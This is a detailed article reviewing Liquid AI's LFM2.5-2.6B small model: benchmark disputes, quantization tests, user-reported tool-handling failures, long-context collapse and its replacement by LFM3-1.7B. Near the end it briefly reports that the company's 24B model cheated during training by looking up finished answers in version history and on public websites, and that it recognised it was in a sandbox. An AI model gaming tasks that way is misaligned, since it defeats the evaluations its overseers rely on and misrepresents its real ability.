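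The group asked for materials including the server commands, the handlers for all five models and the raw outputs. It offered to accept redacted versions, or just confirmation that Liquid AI couldn't disclose them. Liquid AI had not replied under the post by 27 August, though it published new scores for the same rivals in October. Without the settings, outsiders can't tell whether the 56.88% or the 49.43% is closer to what the model can do.

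A smaller problem, in the configuration file that Liquid AI shipped with the model, affected ordinary users. The file set a temperature of 0.1 but didn't turn sampling on, so Hugging Face's Transformers library ignored the temperature and always picked the most likely token, which makes doom loops harder to escape. The user VINAY-UMRETHE noticed the mistake when an upload failed, and proposed a one-line fix on Liquid AI's page, which the company accepted. The problem didn't affect anyone who copied Liquid AI's sample code, which already turned sampling on.

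### Sixty short tasks and six hard ones

Many people run LFM2.5-2.6B in a quantized version, so it matters how much quantization reduces its accuracy. On 6 August, KikoCis, the developer who measured the model's speed on a Mac, tested the 16-bit model and six quantized copies on the same 60 short tasks, using Liquid AI's recommended settings. In 24 tasks the model had to call the right tool, in 20 it had to follow an exact instruction such as a sentence count, and in 16 it had to reply in one of its supported languages. Fixed programs checked every answer.

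The 16-bit model passed 59 of the 60 tasks, and a copy in the popular 4-bit format Q4_K_M passed 57, a difference that could easily be chance. Every copy replied in the right language all 16 times. Quantization therefore did little visible damage, but the tasks were easy and none required a long series of steps.

KikoCis also used encyclopedia text to measure how often each copy's top-ranked next token matched the 16-bit model's. The 8-bit copy matched 98% of the time, the 6-bit copy 95%, Q4_K_M 84% and the 3-bit copy 75%. Most of the mismatches are probably harmless, since one common word can often replace another. But an agent may write thousands of tokens in a session, and a single wrong one in a date or file name can spoil the result.

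Perplexity alone would not have shown this drift. Q4_K_M scored better than the 16-bit model, 40.1 against 46.0 (lower is better), but matched it on only 84% of tokens. KikoCis suggests that heavy post-training has made the model overconfident on plain encyclopedia text, so noise from quantization improves its score there.

With llama.cpp, the 8-bit and Q4_K_M copies each returned six out of six tool calls in the standard format that harnesses expect, so users don't need an adapter. When KikoCis limited replies to 900 tokens, the lower-precision copies sometimes used all of them on reasoning and returned a blank answer. They answered the same prompts correctly when the limit was 2,600 tokens.

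KikoCis then gave the 8-bit copy six tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix real bugs in software projects. The model fixed none of them. It made 95 tool calls without crashing or getting stuck in a loop, so it was working properly with the harness. Six tasks are too few to rank the model, but the result is consistent with Liquid AI's advice not to use it for agentic coding.

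### Artificial Analysis's scores

Artificial Analysis, the company behind AA-Omniscience, combines ten difficult tests into its Intelligence Index. In early September, its page on Liquid AI listed a score of 8 for LFM2.5-2.6B and 7 for the larger LFM2.5-8B-A1B. Both scores carry an asterisk, which appears to mark an estimate made before a full evaluation. Artificial Analysis had no data for several of the ten tests, so the one-point lead is weak evidence that the smaller model is better.

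Opper, which gives developers access to many AI models, lists individual scores on its page for Liquid AI's model. It describes them as independent results behind the same index, and reports that the model scored 8.4 on a previous version of that index.

| Test | What it covers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science, four choices per question | 56% |
| SciCode | Programming for scientific research | 14% |
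| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions from many academic fields | 6% |
| Long-context reasoning | Questions about long sets of documents | 6% |
| GDPval | Realistic professional work | 0% |

Another site, LLMBase, listed Liquid AI's model with an index of 11.0 in late August. LLMBase uses data from Artificial Analysis where available, so the number may come from a different version of the index.

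The 56% on GPQA Diamond is a good result for a model of this size, since guessing gives 25%. It also fits Liquid AI's claim that the model is strong in mathematics and reasoning, though Liquid AI published no score on this test. The 0% on GDPval means that the model's rating was about 500 or below, not that it failed every task. Artificial Analysis rates models by comparing their work, then subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000 to get the score.

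The 6% on long-context reasoning is more worrying because Liquid AI recommends the model for long-context work, but a context limit during testing may explain the score. Each question comes with around 100,000 tokens of documents, and Artificial Analysis lists the model's context window as 32.8K tokens, a quarter of its real size. If Artificial Analysis ran the test through a service with that limit, most of the text didn't fit, and the score is weak evidence of the model's ability.

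Artificial Analysis also measured speed on Liquid AI's own cloud service. The model wrote 199.5 tokens per second, but users waited 13.57 seconds for the first token of the answer. No text arrived for the first 3.55 seconds, and the model then spent 10.02 seconds reasoning. At this speed, it would write about 2,000 tokens of reasoning in that time, a round figure that may have been assumed rather than measured. A phone writing 30 tokens per second would need 67 seconds for the same amount.

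By late November, Artificial Analysis's page on Liquid AI no longer listed LFM2.5-2.6B. The index had also moved to a new version with different tests, so its later scores can't be compared with the September score of 8.

### Praise from users

Only a few users have posted detailed reports about LFM2.5-2.6B, although Liquid AI's model page shows 116,730 downloads in one month. People often post about a model because something has gone badly or well, and most of these users don't say which copy of the model or which settings they used. Their reports can show that a failure happens, but not how often, or whether the original model caused it.

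Some of the praise contains little evidence. In a launch-week post on Liquid AI's page, one user called the model's low memory use "a breath of fresh air" and agreed with the focus on agents. The user also hoped that a future model would support Indonesian, which LFM2.5-2.6B already supports, so they may not have used the model much. A longer comment under Liquid AI's Hugging Face announcement repeats the company's opening paragraph with an unrelated brand name inserted, and looks like advertising.

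A more convincing sign is that developers built on the model. In *LFM2.5-2.6B-Hex*, hxii described fine-tuning the model on reasoning examples from a larger one, for use in a personal assistant, and reported an overall improvement on a private benchmark. That suggests the model responds well to further training, but also that the original had room to improve as an assistant.

### Trusting bad tool results and rejecting good ones

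The most serious complaints are about how the model handles tool results. One commenter under Liquid AI's announcement ran an agent that fetched data through MCP, a common standard for connecting tools to models. The data arrived in the wrong format, and the model presented it as fact. Google's Gemma 4 E4B did not make this mistake in a similar run. The commenter wasn't sure whether the model or a vague prompt was at fault.

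Liquid AI's launch benchmarks wouldn't necessarily reveal this problem. LFM2.5-2.6B often declined to answer on AA-Omniscience, but that benchmark doesn't use tools. A model can learn to decline questions it can't reliably answer from memory and still accept whatever a tool returns. In the calendar errand, it could take a garbled date from the notes and create an entry on the wrong day without signaling any doubt.

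Another user described the opposite failure. The model couldn't edit a file, so it rewrote the file and lost the existing contents. When the user told it what had happened, it read the file again and still described the edit as correct. It also didn't follow instructions to check its work with tools, and later failed to find a file in a directory of only three files.

A possible explanation is that the model reads its own earlier statements along with the tool results. Once it has written several times that the edit succeeded, it becomes more likely to write so again, much as in a doom loop. Part of this session was coding work, but listing three files is a basic skill for any agent.

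### Stray tool-call markers

A user on Liquid AI's page reported that about half of their tool calls ended with the two special markers that normally enclose a call. The problem usually appeared after five or more rounds of tool use, when the model should have written its final answer. It happened even when the harness offered no tools in that round. The same prompt usually worked in a fresh conversation.

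In reply, the company requested sample conversations and asked whether the markers were empty or had a function name and arguments between them. The distinction matters because a harness can delete an empty pair, whereas a complete call would mean that the model hadn't recognized that the job was finished. A second user then wrote that the same thing happened occasionally in the Pi harness and was hard to reproduce.

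The first user was running a 6-bit copy and wondered whether quantization was the cause. KikoCis's results make this less likely, since the 6-bit copy passed 22 of 24 tool-call tasks and the 16-bit model passed 23. But those tasks required only one call each, so they didn't test what happens after five rounds. The earlier calls in the conversation may make the model more likely to write another.

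### Changing language and losing track

One commenter found that, even with the recommended settings, mentioning "kaomojis", the Japanese name for faces made of text characters, caused the model to switch to Japanese. The commenter still considered the model competitive in its class. In KikoCis's test the model always replied in the right language, but each question was entirely in one language, with no foreign word to trigger a switch.

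The user with the overwritten file also complained more broadly that the model "feels great in the initial part of the context but falls apart later". This user expected a model with a 128K-token window to remain usable up to about 64K. The stray markers also appeared late in conversations, and the 6% result on long-context reasoning also suggests a weakness with long contexts. Such a weakness is plausible because the model has only eight attention layers.

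But none of this evidence shows that the model itself was responsible, because either user may have set a small context, such as the 4,096 tokens in Liquid AI's sample command, or compressed the KV cache. KikoCis didn't test long contexts, and neither user posted the full conversation or said how many tokens it contained.

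## October 2026: Liquid AI's re-test and the successor LFM3

On 27 October 2026, Liquid AI published a second set of scores for LFM2.5-2.6B in the post that introduced LFM3, its next generation of models. The post compares the new LFM3-1.7B with the August model and four others, giving 29 scores for each. Since August, Liquid AI has removed Google's gemma-4-E2B from the comparison and added MiniCPM5-2B, which has 2.5 billion parameters and is the first rival of about the same size as LFM2.5-2.6B in any of the company's comparisons.

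LFM2.5-2.6B has the lowest average of the six models, 31.55. Gemma 4 E4B is just above it at 31.74, MiniCPM5-2B and Qwen3.5-4B are at about 39, and Qwen3.5-9B is at 47.24. In August, Liquid AI had presented LFM2.5-2.6B as competitive with Qwen3.5-9B. The difference comes partly from new tests and partly from new scores on the old ones.

### Nine tests, run twice

Nine of the twelve launch benchmarks appear again in October. Each cell gives the August score, then the October score.

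| Benchmark | LFM2.5-2.6B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | −29.50 → −33.17 | −50.43 → −28.00 | −54.30 → −57.17 | −49.03 → −15.33 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 59.41 → 60.57 | 69.86 → 69.86 | 60.85 → 61.99 | 63.77 → 71.00 |
| IFBench | 59.17 → 60.48 | 56.47 → 48.84 | 48.40 → 38.16 | 39.24 → 44.56 |
| Multi-IF | 80.07 → 84.80 | 62.55 → 84.44 | 55.67 → 80.32 | 77.35 → 81.03 |
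| IFStruct | 85.49 → 82.18 | 78.50 → 89.20 | 36.25 → 87.05 | 76.65 → 78.45 |
| BFCLv4 | 56.88 → 55.89 | 60.13 → 62.83 | 50.56 → 55.12 | 46.39 → 48.25 |
| ToolSandbox | 77.83 → 78.04 | 76.44 → 76.41 | 75.55 → 75.40 | 65.00 → 69.27 |
| Claw-Eval average | 62.85 → 62.63 | 66.53 → 66.53 | 62.28 → 61.96 | 58.02 → 56.14 |
| BrowseComp+ | 26.89 → 26.33 | 27.23 → 38.00 | 24.46 → 24.67 | 15.90 → 21.00 |

LFM2.5-2.6B's scores changed little, moving up or down by an average of 1.8 points, compared with 7.2 for Gemma 4 E4B, 8.5 for Qwen3.5-9B and 10.5 for Qwen3.5-4B. The parameters of all four models were fixed by August, so the changes must come from how the company ran or scored the tests, or from chance, which could move a score by a few points but not by 50.

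The text around the table doesn't mention the August scores or explain the changes. The most likely reason for the largest change is how Qwen3.5-4B's reasoning was handled. In *Request for Historical Evaluation Manifests for LFM2.5 Benchmark Reproduction*, the outside group had already moved that model's IFStruct score between 16.00% and 86.00% by changing only its reasoning settings, and the new score of 87.05% is just above that range.

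Reasoning settings may also explain why the two Qwen models' scores changed in the same direction on each of the other instruction-following tests. Both gained more than 20 points on Multi-IF and lost 8 to 10 on IFBench, which is more likely to have a common cause than to be chance. But better settings should not have lowered their IFBench scores, so the October scores aren't necessarily correct either.

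Two of Qwen3.5-9B's scores, on LiveCodeBench and Claw-Eval, match August's to the hundredth, so the company probably copied them rather than running the tests again. The October table labels the BrowseComp+ questions a subset, so Qwen3.5-9B's gain of almost 11 points could partly reflect different questions. But the scores of LFM2.5-2.6B and Qwen3.5-4B moved by less than a point, so the subset isn't simply easier.

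### The leads that survived

LFM2.5-2.6B still has the best ToolSandbox score of the August models. Its lead over Qwen3.5-9B is small, at 1.6 points, but has now appeared in two runs. On IFBench, its lead over the August rivals grew to 11.6 points because the Qwen models' scores fell, though MiniCPM5-2B beats it with 62.08. On Multi-IF, its lead over Qwen3.5-9B shrank from 17.5 points in August to 0.4 in October.

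LFM2.5-2.6B has lost its lead on IFStruct, a test that Liquid AI designed. Qwen3.5-9B now beats it by 7 points and Qwen3.5-4B by 5.

On BFCLv4, LFM2.5-2.6B's lead over Qwen3.5-4B fell from 6.3 points to 0.8. Liquid AI again measured about 56% for its own model, but this doesn't explain why the outside group got only 49.43%.

LFM2.5-2.6B also lost its lead on AA-Omniscience, which the company had summarized as "leads on knowledge". Per 100 questions, the two sets of scores work out as follows:

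| Model | Correct, August | Wrong, August | Correct, October | Wrong, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 8.1 | 37.6 | 8.8 | 41.9 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8.3 | 57.4 | 9.8 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.3 | 71.7 | 13.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 17.6 | 71.9 | 15.7 | 72.8 |

LFM2.5-2.6B had led because it declined questions that its rivals guessed at. In October, Gemma 4 E4B declined far more often and still got slightly more questions right, so it is now better on both counts. Qwen3.5-9B gave 30 fewer wrong answers but also 8 fewer correct ones. It may have been more cautious under a different prompt, or the software may have received some blank replies, which a grader would probably count as declining, making the model look more honest than it is. The scores can't distinguish these explanations, but the change from a 20-point lead to an 18-point deficit means they don't reliably measure which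 model declines the questions it can't answer correctly.

Across the nine tests, LFM2.5-2.6B beat Qwen3.5-9B on five in August and three in October. Its wins against Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma 4 E4B each fell from eight to seven. It still compares well with models up to three times its size on these tests. The claim about Qwen3.5-9B, which is nearly four times its size, has weakened most.

### Reliability and longer jobs

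The October table adds a stricter score for Claw-Eval, the share of tasks that a model passes three times in a row. LFM2.5-2.6B and Qwen3.5-4B have similar average scores, 62.6 and 62.0, but LFM2.5-2.6B passes only 37.5% of tasks three times in a row, compared with 43.0% for Qwen3.5-4B. This consistency matters when an agent works unattended, such as when it sorts email overnight.

Most of the other new agent tests went much worse:

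| Benchmark | LFM2.5-2.6B | MiniCPM5-2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | LFM3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveClaw | 14.70 | 30.37 | 20.36 | 19.94 | 35.77 | 45.60 |
| WebArena-Verified | 3.02 | 9.11 | 17.06 | 21.92 | 28.94 | 38.42 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | 7.94 | 13.41 | 9.86 | 25.96 | 28.97 | 28.20 |
| AutomationBench | 0.94 | 4.71 | 1.92 | 8.67 | 15.10 | 41.29 |
| MCP-Atlas | 16.45 | 26.38 | 6.19 | 41.37 | 42.67 | 32.57 |
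| SWE-bench Verified | 18.00 | 34.80 | 0.50 | 41.20 | 51.20 | 43.40 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 0.00 | 5.62 | 0.00 | 13.48 | 17.98 | 12.92 |

LFM2.5-2.6B completed about 3% of WebArena-Verified and 1% of AutomationBench, which Liquid AI describes as long tasks in browsers and business apps. It came last on both, and on LiveClaw and EnterpriseOps-Gym too. Size doesn't account for the low scores, because the slightly smaller MiniCPM5-2B beat it on all seven tests in the table.

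The last two tests cover coding. The 0.00 on Terminal-Bench, which consists of jobs at a computer's command line, doesn't contradict Liquid AI's claims, because the company had advised against agentic coding from the start. The 18% on SWE-bench Verified is somewhat better than you might expect from the outside developer KikoCis's test, in which the model fixed none of six bugs. But the two results are compatible, because a model that fixes 18% of bugs would fix none of six random ones about 30% of the time.

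The October agent scores are harder to reconcile with the launch results. In August, LFM2.5-2.6B scored close to the Qwen models on all three of the longer agent benchmarks. One was Claw-Eval, where even an attempt that achieves nothing can earn some points, and the other two ran in OpenClaw, a program used in the model's training. The October tests include settings that may have been less common in its training. Browser sessions and business apps also fill the context with page contents and tool results, so a weakness with long text would lower these scores too.

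Liquid AI chose both sets of tests, and in October it had a newer model to promote. LFM3-1.7B does unusually well on some of the tests the company added. It scored 41.29 on AutomationBench, more than two and a half times the score of Qwen3.5-9B, a model more than five times its size. This suggests that LFM3-1.7B's training included similar tasks. The new tests may therefore exaggerate how far LFM2.5-2.6B is behind, but most of the other companies' models in the table also did better than LFM2.5-2.6B.

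### Nearly zero on long texts

Unlike the launch table, the October one includes two dedicated long-context tests:

| Benchmark | LFM2.5-2.6B | MiniCPM5-2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | LFM3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-LCR | 6.00 | 49.34 | 39.33 | 52.67 | 62.00 | 52.83 |
| RULER at 128K | 1.15 | 37.96 | 18.82 | 84.63 | 87.11 | 65.56 |

AA-LCR is an Artificial Analysis test that gives the model about 100,000 tokens of documents per question. RULER is a set of synthetic tasks that NVIDIA researchers designed in 2024 to measure how much of its advertised context window a model can use. A program generates each prompt at a chosen length, together with the correct answer, and then checks whether the model's reply contains that answer.

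In RULER's simplest tasks, the program hides a sentence such as "The magic number for the meeting room is 7421" in a long filler text, and the model has to give the number. Harder versions hide many similar sentences, and the model has to give one or several of the numbers. Another task scatters a chain of assignments through the text, such as X1 = 7421, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2, and the model has to list every variable that equals 7421. In other tasks, it has to find the most frequent words in a long list, or answer an ordinary question from one relevant passage among many irrelevant ones.

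LFM2.5-2.6B scored 1.15 out of 100, which means it found almost nothing. A score so far below its rivals' needs an explanation.

Eight attention layers should be enough for LFM2.5-2.6B to score far higher than 1.15, if it has learned to use them. LFM3-1.7B scored 65.56 with just six layers that can reach the whole text. Having so few may still make retrieval more fragile, because every distant fact has to pass through those eight layers, and few others can take over if training damages one.

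Training is a more plausible cause. The phase that extended the window to 128K may have been too short, or later fine-tuning on written reasoning may have damaged long-range recall, as it has in other hybrid models. One of the six teachers specialized in long context, which should have helped, but Liquid AI has never published that teacher's scores.

The test may also have left the model too little room to answer. A 128K prompt takes up nearly the whole window of 131,072 tokens. RULER's original version allows at most 128 tokens for an answer, which is enough to state a number but not to write out the reasoning first, as this model always does. LFM2.5-2.6B might have found the right sentence and run out of space before giving the answer. LFM3-1.7B's window is twice as long, so it would not have had this problem. A lack of room can't easily explain the 6.00 on AA-LCR, though, since documents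 of 100,000 tokens leave about 31,000 for the reasoning and the answer.

That leaves a fault in the software or its settings. A server may have rejected long prompts altogether, or the files that Liquid AI distributes with the model may have contained a wrong position setting, which would affect everyone who uses them. The company had already corrected a mistake in the sampling settings in those files. Shortened prompts would fit the score less well. If a server had kept only the last 32,768 tokens, the window that Artificial Analysis listed for the model, about a quarter of RULER's hidden sentences would still have been there, and a model that handles texts of that length should have scored well above 1.15.

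Artificial Analysis also reported a score of 6% for the model on AA-LCR. If Liquid AI ran the test itself, two separate runs produced the same low score, which makes a one-off fault unlikely. If it copied Artificial Analysis's number, there has been only one run.

Scores at shorter lengths would help to separate these explanations. If the model did well at 64K but collapsed at 128K, it probably ran out of room or hit a software limit. A steady decline from 32K on would point to the model itself. The October table gives RULER scores only at 128K, and the table for LFM2.5-24B-A2B, a larger model that Liquid AI released two weeks earlier, has no long-context test.

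The new scores support the complaint posted under Liquid AI's August announcement that the model gets worse later in its context. But they come from texts of 100,000 tokens or more, so they are little evidence of how it performs at 10,000 or 20,000. Liquid AI's model card recommends the model for long-context work and sets agent programs to use the full window, but neither is a good idea for anyone who hasn't tested the model on texts of that length.

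### What LFM3 changed in the design

LFM3-1.7B has 1.73 billion parameters in 24 layers. Of these, 13 are gated short convolutions, 6 are global attention layers that cover the whole text, and 5 are sliding-window attention layers that cover only the most recent 256 tokens. LFM2.5-2.6B has no sliding-window layers, only convolutions that cover three tokens and attention layers that cover the whole text.

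Liquid AI found this mix by repeating its hardware search, this time for agents that work with long contexts. It tried replacing some convolutions with other layer types, and sliding-window attention gave the best trade-off between quality and speed. These layers need to store keys and values for only 256 tokens, so their part of the KV cache stops growing early in a conversation.

The convolutions' kernel size rose from 3 to 7, so each token now mixes with the six before it. Ignoring global attention, you can work out how far back information can travel through the whole stack:

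$$13 \times 6 + 5 \times 255 = 1{,}353 \text{ tokens}$$

The corresponding distance in LFM2.5-2.6B is 44 tokens. LFM3-1.7B can therefore use a date from a page or two earlier without its global layers, so those layers can be used more for distant text. The model still needs them to use a fact from 100,000 tokens back.

The attention layers also have gates now. An attention head takes a weighted average of earlier tokens' values, with weights that add up to 1, so it has to return something even when no earlier token is relevant. In LFM3, the model multiplies each head's output by

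$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

where $x$ is a number that the layer computes. If $x$ is 4, the head keeps 98% of its output, and if $x$ is −4, it keeps 2% and is practically off. Liquid AI says this can make training more stable and suppress unusually large values inside the network. Such values are a problem for quantization, because a 4-bit format with room for one huge number has to store the ordinary ones coarsely.

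LFM3 also changes RoPE, which encodes a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in the queries and keys. LFM2.5-2.6B rotates every pair, but LFM3's global attention layers use partial RoPE, which rotates the faster half of the pairs and leaves the slower half unrotated. The unrotated pairs match on content regardless of distance, so in those dimensions a query about the meeting date can match "Tuesday" equally well whether it is 100 or 100,000 tokens back. Removing the slow rotations also means they can't reach angles at long distances that weren't covered in training. This could plausibly have contributed to the better RULER score, although Liquid AI doesn't claim that.

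Finally, each block now normalizes both its input and its output, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a moderate range. The company says it kept these smaller changes only where they improved quality without a meaningful loss of speed, but doesn't give a score for each.

### A smaller model with better scores

LFM3-1.7B has about 35% fewer parameters than LFM2.5-2.6B but beats it on 28 of the 29 scores. The exception is the share of correct answers on AA-Omniscience, where LFM3-1.7B got 7.07% and LFM2.5-2.6B got 8.75%. The largest gains are 64 points on RULER, 47 on AA-LCR and 40 on AutomationBench. The gains are smaller on tests where the older model already did well, such as 2.3 points on ToolSandbox and 12.6 on IFBench.

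LFM3-1.7B's average of 49.37 is slightly above Qwen3.5-9B's 47.24. In *Liquid AI, 텍스트, 비전, 오디오, 옴니, 결정 모델을 처리하는 2B 규모의 LFM3*, a summary for Korean developers, 박 (2026) notes that Liquid AI picked the 29 tests and that LFM3-1.7B trails larger models on agentic coding, knowledge and 128K contexts. The average also counts AA-Omniscience three times, as the index, the share of correct answers and the non-hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B does very well on two of these because it declines to answer about 86% of the questions. Without the three AA-Omniscience scores, both models average 51.2, so the whole lead comes from one test that rewards declining. A tie is still a strong result for a model with less than a fifth of Qwen3.5-9B's parameters.

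The comparison with LFM2.5-2.6B doesn't show how much the new layers contributed, because the training changed as well. Liquid AI pre-trained LFM3-1.7B on 22 trillion tokens rather than 34 trillion, and included more mathematics, scientific papers and complete code repositories. That is about 12,700 tokens per parameter, compared with 12,600 for the older model, and pre-training took less than half the computation. The last 3.5 trillion tokens were higher-quality text with more tool calls and records of agents at work, and Liquid AI extended the context window to 256K during that stage.

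Liquid AI also changed post-training. Supervised fine-tuning alone used 1.75 trillion tokens, or 8% of the amount used in pre-training. The company then applied reinforcement learning in many domains at once, from mathematics to database queries, with a penalty for long answers. For LFM2.5-2.6B, it had gone straight from supervised fine-tuning to training separate specialist models. Either the new data or the new layers could explain most of the improvement, and only a model with the old layers and the new training would show which.

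LFM2.5-24B-A2B, released on 13 October, keeps the older mix of convolutions and attention, but is a mixture of experts that uses about 2 billion of its 24 billion parameters per token. Liquid AI measured 48.09 on LiveClaw and 27.69 on AutomationBench for this model, against 14.70 and 0.94 for LFM2.5-2.6B two weeks later, which suggests that the older design doesn't prevent a model from doing well on such agent tasks. But the 24B model has about nine times as many parameters, which take up at least 12 GB at 4 bits each, and its post-training included an extra round of distillation for agent work. Liquid AI also reported that, during the training of its specialist teachers, the model cheated by searching a project's version history and public websites for the finished answers, and worked out that it was in a sandbox. The company tightened the sandboxes and says that all its published scores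 for the 24B model come from sealed environments.

### Replacement after fifteen weeks

Liquid AI's *Deprecated models*, last updated on 16 November, lists LFM2.5-2.6B and recommends LFM3-1.7B instead. Developers can still download the older model, but it will receive no further updates. If a mistake in the model's files caused the long-context scores, the company is therefore unlikely to correct it.

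The replacement, LFM3-1.7B, should be an improvement for most users. At about 4 bits per parameter, it takes up 1.05 GB, compared with 1.60 GB for LFM2.5-2.6B, and the licence is the same. Liquid AI doesn't give a direct speed comparison, but says that with 8,000 tokens in context, LFM3-1.7B is about 25% faster for its size than the 1.2-billion-parameter LFM2 model.

Switching has some drawbacks, such as having to adapt software to LFM3's different tool-call format. According to Liquid AI's *Liquid Foundation Models*, LFM3-1.7B also has no drafter, so it can't use the technique that more than doubled the older model's speed on a laptop. When 박 checked on 28 October, llama.cpp already supported the new model, but Hugging Face's Transformers library could run it only if the user allowed the library to execute code downloaded with the model.
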